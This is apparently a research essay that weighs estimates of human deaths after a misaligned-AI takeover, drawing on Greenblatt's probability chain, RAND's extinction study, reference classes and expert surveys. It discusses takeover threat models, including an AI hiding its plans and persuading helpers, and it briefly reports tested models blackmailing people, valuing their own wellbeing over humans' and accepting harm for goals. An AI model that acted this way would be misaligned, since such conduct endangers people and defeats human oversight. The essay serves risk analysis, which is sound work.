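How humans treat other species is a rough test of what slight concern achieves. The screwworm has survived mainly because eradicating it everywhere would cost too much, but genetic methods such as gene drives might make eradication affordable. A gene drive is an engineered gene that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half. Even a drive that makes females infertile can spread through a wild population and cause it to collapse.

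In *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, Kaebnick and colleagues (2025) examined whether it would be right to use genome modification to eliminate the screwworm, invasive rodents and a malaria-carrying mosquito. They concluded that deliberate extinction might be acceptable, but only extremely rarely. Supporters point to the suffering that screwworms cause and to malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year. Opponents answer that extinction is irreversible, that it could have unexpected effects on other wildlife, and that a species has value in itself.

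The objection in this debate is to killing the last of the insects, and hardly anyone objects to killing billions of them. This protects the species but not most of its members. An AI that cared about humanity in the same way might keep a few thousand people alive and let the rest die. It might keep only stored samples, as governments have done with the smallpox virus, which officially survives in one American and one Russian laboratory.

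People have sometimes given up a great deal for a species that was no use to them. In 1978, the US Supreme Court stopped the Tellico Dam in Tennessee to save a small fish called the snail darter, even though the government had already spent more than $100 million on the dam. Congress exempted the dam from the law the next year, and the builders finished it. Public concern was not enough to stop the dam, but it was enough to fund biologists who moved some of the fish to other rivers, which is partly why the species survived.

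*Financing Nature* (Deutz et al., 2020) estimated that the world spends between $124 billion and $143 billion a year on protecting biodiversity, more than a billion times Christiano's $100. Species continue to disappear, largely because people want the same land, and leaving it alone would mean giving up far more than a trillionth of what people have. How people treat other species is a better guide to how an AI confined to the Earth might treat people than to how one with the resources of many stars would.

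### What language models' choices reveal

Researchers have also tried to measure how much existing models value human lives. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose one outcome from each of many pairs. They then assigned the outcomes numbers that best predicted each model's choices. Larger models chose more consistently. The researchers used the numbers to calculate how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another. GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

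Taken at face value, these results suggest that GPT-4o values people, but some far more than others. However, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that small changes in how researchers put a question can alter the values a model appears to hold. A model that must pick one of two options also can't answer that it considers the lives equal.

Even a perfect survey of this kind would not settle whether slight concern would protect people. Most current chatbots would probably say, if asked, that they would give up a trillionth of their resources to save humanity, but they give up nothing by saying so. Better evidence comes from how a model behaves when harming people would help it. In the model that Jaipersaud and Creager tested, a more important goal could outweigh the severity of the harm. An AI like that might kill people when it had a lot to gain,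 even if it would otherwise spare them.

Yudkowsky warns against concluding that someone doesn't want a thing just because they have never had the chance to take it. He had in mind easygoing people, who have never been offered the universe, but the same is true of every existing model. The If Anyone Builds It page argues that acting nicely 95% of the time doesn't make an AI 95% nice, since many different motives could produce the same behaviour while its options are limited.

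Developers also keep changing how they train their models. Anthropic's newer models no longer blackmail people in the company's test, and the value that later models place on human life could change as much, in either direction. GPT-4o's ranking of lives in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how a later system capable of taking over would value people.

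## Estimates of how many people would die

Nobody knows how much a future AI would gain by killing people or how much it would care about them, but several writers have used their guesses to estimate the death toll. These estimates are easy to misread because some give the overall chance that AI kills everyone, while others give the chance that it does so if it takes over, which is much higher. For example, if AI has a 20% chance of taking over, and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does, the overall chance of extinction is 10%.

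### How Greenblatt reaches 25% and 50%

Greenblatt gives the most detailed estimate, in notes for Redwood Research that he describes as low-effort. He assumes that misaligned AIs have taken over, and estimates both the chance of human extinction and the average share of people now alive who would die. He defines extinction as the takeover causing every human to die within 300 years. He counts some living people as dead, such as someone whose brain an AI has rewired without consent to make them a very different person.

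He considers three causes of death. The largest is industrial expansion, where he reasons roughly as follows:

1. There is an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small reason to keep people alive, because it cares slightly or because someone else would reward it.
2. There is a 20% chance that a small reason isn't enough, for example because the AI is impatient. This leaves 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%, which he rounds to 70%.
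3. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares much more than slightly, which would probably overcome those obstacles. This lowers the 20% to about 15% and raises the 68% to 72%.
4. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly, which raises people's chances slightly further.

He concludes that the expansion has about a 25% chance of killing a large share of people, including a 15% chance of killing everyone. He doesn't explain how he gets from 25% to 15%. But he also gives a 15% chance that the AI has no reason at all to keep people alive, in which case he expects its industry to kill everyone.

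He thinks the other two causes are less likely to lead to extinction. He gives a 4% chance that an AI wipes people out because it actively wants to kill them or do something equivalent. If the expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Adding 15%, 4% and 5% gives 24%, which he rounds to 25%.

He assumes that about 35% of people die in the 75% of cases without extinction, so the average death toll is 25% + 0.75 × 35%, or about 51% of people. The 35% is consistent with his other guesses, which imply that when some people survive, the expansion kills about 16% of people, the takeover 21% and hostile motives 3%. If the three are independent, 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97 = 64% of people survive and 36% die.

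### The guesses that matter most

The table changes one of these guesses at a time. It uses a simplified version of the estimate that treats the three causes as independent and assumes the expansion kills everyone only if the AI has no reason to spare people. With Greenblatt's numbers, this version gives 22% for extinction instead of his rounded 25%.

| Change | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
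|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 50% |
| The AI has a 50% chance of having some reason to spare people, not 85% | 54% | 71% |
| That chance is 12.5% | 89% | 93% |
| No AI actively wants people dead | 19% | 47% |
| The takeover has a 20% chance of killing everyone, not 5% | 35% | 58% |
| The takeover kills half of people on average, not a quarter | 22% | 67% |

The chance of extinction depends mainly on whether the AI has some reason to keep people alive. The values in the table come from disagreements about how likely that is. One reader of the notes could put it no higher than 10–15%, with 1% for preferences picked up in training, 1% for deals with humans in other possible worlds, and 5–10% for aliens. Christiano wrote in his comments on Soares's post that he could see the chance that an AI cares a bit being as low as 50%, but not 10%.

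The reader defends the 1% by arguing that developers able to make an AI care about people in a lasting way would probably have prevented the takeover too, so a takeover would be evidence that their efforts had gone badly wrong. This is a good reason to expect less concern for people from an AI that has taken over than from AIs in general. The argument is weaker if slight concern can arise by accident, as Christiano expects, because the AI could then have it even if the developers' efforts had failed.

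The average death toll also depends heavily on how the AI takes over. Greenblatt says the takeover itself could kill a majority of people or almost nobody, and his 25% is a guess between the two.

### Estimates that assume other things

A commenter who replied to Greenblatt expects either few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back and then win or lose completely. The commenter gives a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny group of captive survivors, an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures do not assume a takeover. If one happens, the commenter expects about 89% of people to die.

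The commenter doesn't explain how they got 89%, but a simple calculation gives the same figure. Suppose every takeover kills more than 1% of people, and the intermediate cases kill half of humanity on average. The expected share of humanity killed in a takeover is then (29 + 4) / (29 + 8), or 89%. If a further 10 percentage points were takeovers that killed hardly anyone, the figure would fall to 33/47, or 70%. Part of the gap between 89% and Greenblatt's 50% may therefore come from different views on whether an AI could take over without killing many people.

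The commenter also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh its options carefully. The commenter argues that when current models defy people, they have usually lapsed into a confused or malicious persona, and that a powerful AI in that state might kill everyone even at great risk to itself. If so, arguments about how little an AI would lose by sparing people would matter less. But not every serious case so far fits this description. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued their goal with some care, even though they were mistaken about the scorer.

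Christiano thinks that a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares called the death of literally everyone "the most likely outcome". Yudkowsky prefers not to give a percentage, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He and Soares are close to certain that everyone dies if developers build superhuman AI with present methods. In the discussion of his post, though, Soares said he was not highly confident in ruling out a small future for humans somewhere, such as in an alien zoo.

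Several recent warnings cover only the next ten years. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction in that time at more than 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who pioneered the methods behind modern AI, told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate, adding that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

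| Who | Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 25% chance of extinction; 50% of people die on average | A takeover by misaligned AIs |
| Christiano | About a 50% chance that billions die | An AI takeover |
| The commenter | 89% of people die on average | An AI takeover |
| The commenter | 29% extinction or a tiny captive remnant; 8% intermediate; 63% under 1% killed | No takeover assumed |
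| Yudkowsky and Soares | Near-certain extinction | Developers build superhuman AI with present methods |
| Hubinger | Over 10% chance of extinction within ten years | No takeover assumed |
| Hinton | 10% chance of extinction within ten years is "not unreasonable" | No takeover assumed |

Hubinger's figure is harder to reconcile with Greenblatt's than it looks. If AI can cause extinction only after a takeover, and only a quarter of takeovers lead to extinction, a 10% chance of extinction requires at least a 40% chance of takeover within the decade, and more if some extinctions take longer than ten years. If 95% of takeovers quickly killed everyone, the required chance of takeover would be only about 11%.

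Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements about these numbers should change what people do. Christiano finds the risk of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. Another participant in the discussion of Soares's post objected that most people care far more about whether their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so telling them they will almost certainly die would mislead them if the real chance were much lower. Soares replied that he does expect something he would plainly call death.

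### Whether killing everyone is feasible

These estimates assume that an AI could kill everyone if it had reason to. RAND, an American research organisation, examined this assumption in a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report's main conclusion is that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. Michael Vermeer, who led the research, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely spread.

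The team considered nuclear war, disease and climate change. It concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, but it could not rule out extinction by disease or by deliberate changes to the climate. Either would be extremely difficult, and neither could happen by accident. To succeed, an AI would need to do four things:

- adopt extinction as an objective
- gain control of the physical systems that create the threat
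- persuade people to help, and hide its plans for long enough
- keep operating after the people who support it have gone

The RAND team studied whether an AI could exterminate humanity, not whether it would try. The requirement that extinction be an objective therefore does not apply to an AI whose factories overheat the planet, which could cause extinction without aiming at it. RAND's conclusions are a reason to keep the 5% estimate for the takeover itself low. They have much less bearing on the 15% estimate for industrial expansion, which assumes an AI that already controls the world and no longer needs human labour.

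Even an extremely deadly attack would probably leave survivors. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament argued that remote populations would survive. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, so an AI would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million. Excluding the highest and lowest 5% of answers, specialists and experienced forecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction this century at anywhere from about one in a million to 37%.

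*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, on the website AISafety.info, argues that even people in remote places would face the side effects of what the AI did after taking over. An industrial economy can keep growing until it reaches everyone, whereas a bomb has a limited blast radius and some people are immune to a disease. An AI might heat the planet, or it might cool its surroundings almost to absolute zero because computers can run more efficiently in the cold. The page accepts that people might survive if someone stopped the AI partway, or if the AI cared a little about them.

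The two arguments are compatible because they apply to different periods. A remote village might survive an attack and then die 50 years later when the AI's industry reached it. The difficulty of finding the last survivors is therefore a stronger objection to a prediction of extinction within ten years than to Greenblatt's estimate, which allows 300 years. Extinction within a decade would require a very thorough attack or extremely fast industrial growth.

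### Estimates from past extinctions

Other forecasters distrust chains of guesses and prefer to start from how often similar events, which they call a reference class, have happened. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected several reference classes for AI and gave the most weight to what happens to other species when a much more intelligent one appears.

| Comparison | Share of species lost |
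|---|---|
| Large animals that died out soon after humans arrived | 50% |
| The same losses averaged over the eight living great ape species | 6.25% |
| The same losses averaged over about 450 primate species | 0.11% |
| Mammals that could die out within 100 years, judging by their present status | 16% |
| Birds lost for each predatory mammal that people introduce | 0.6% |

He averages over apes and primates because many of them are intelligent too, and he knows of none except humans that has caused extinctions. The choice between rows changes the answer by a factor of several hundred. The undivided 50% seems more relevant to what would happen after a takeover, because the average includes species, such as gorillas, that have never taken over. But the 50% is the share of species that vanished, and it doesn't measure how many animals died in the species that survived.

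He also looks at inventions that people once feared. None has caused human extinction, but that doesn't show the chance is zero. Under his statistical starting assumption, after *n* feared inventions without an extinction, the chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5 / (*n* + 1). That is about 6% after seven such inventions and 0.6% after 81. The result depends on which inventions he counts as feared and, as he acknowledges, on the starting assumption.

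His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes. His averages run from about 0.03% to 4%, and much of that gap comes from the kind of average he uses. For two estimates of 50% and 0.11%, the ordinary average is 25%. His alternative, the geometric mean of the odds, is about 3%, because very small estimates pull it down much further.

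Freitas-Groff's averages for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control are much higher, about 16% to 26%. He considers this gap a distinctive result of the method. The gap supports treating loss of control separately from death. However, the resource averages include governments' share of spending and forecasts of automation, which are poor comparisons for a hostile takeover.

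Critics of this method complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side offers whichever comparison suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. He calls the work rough and says his figures are a starting point, to be adjusted for other arguments. His figures can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's 25%, because they aren't conditional on a takeover.

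### What surveys ask about

In the best-known surveys, AI researchers estimate the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so their answers don't separate extinction from loss of control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer in 2023 was 5% and the mean 16.2%. In the latest round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

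Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the latest round replied, and the survey's organisers think it underrepresents people at the leading AI companies. Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that individual answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, but their answers are not independent evidence because the models learned from human writing, including writing about this risk.

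Small changes in wording also matter. In the 2022 round, one group's median estimate was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, while another group's was 10% for the same outcome caused specifically by a failure to control AI. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so the difference must come from who answered or how they read the question.

The estimates vary even more with who is asked. The median answer to a similar question was about 50% among the audience at a public event at Harvard. Among 59 people at a 2026 meeting on existential risk, the median was 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. One of them put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Similarly, *Quick polls on AGI doom* puts disempowerment at 60% and a catastrophe with mass deaths much lower.

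SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would escape human control, and 53% that it would destroy humanity. The gap is much narrower than in Freitas-Groff's figures. But the poll counted how many people considered each outcome likely, so 53% is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

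News reports can also confuse takeover with extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which is a warning about takeover. He had earlier estimated that a takeover would have only about an even chance of killing billions of people.

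In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median answers.

| Catastrophe happens by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The same panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a single event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The experts therefore expect serious accidents or attacks but consider deaths on the scale of Greenblatt's average unlikely. They may think a takeover is unlikely, or they may expect most people to survive one, so they don't necessarily disagree with him about takeovers. To find out which, a survey would have to ask them how many people would die if AI did take over.
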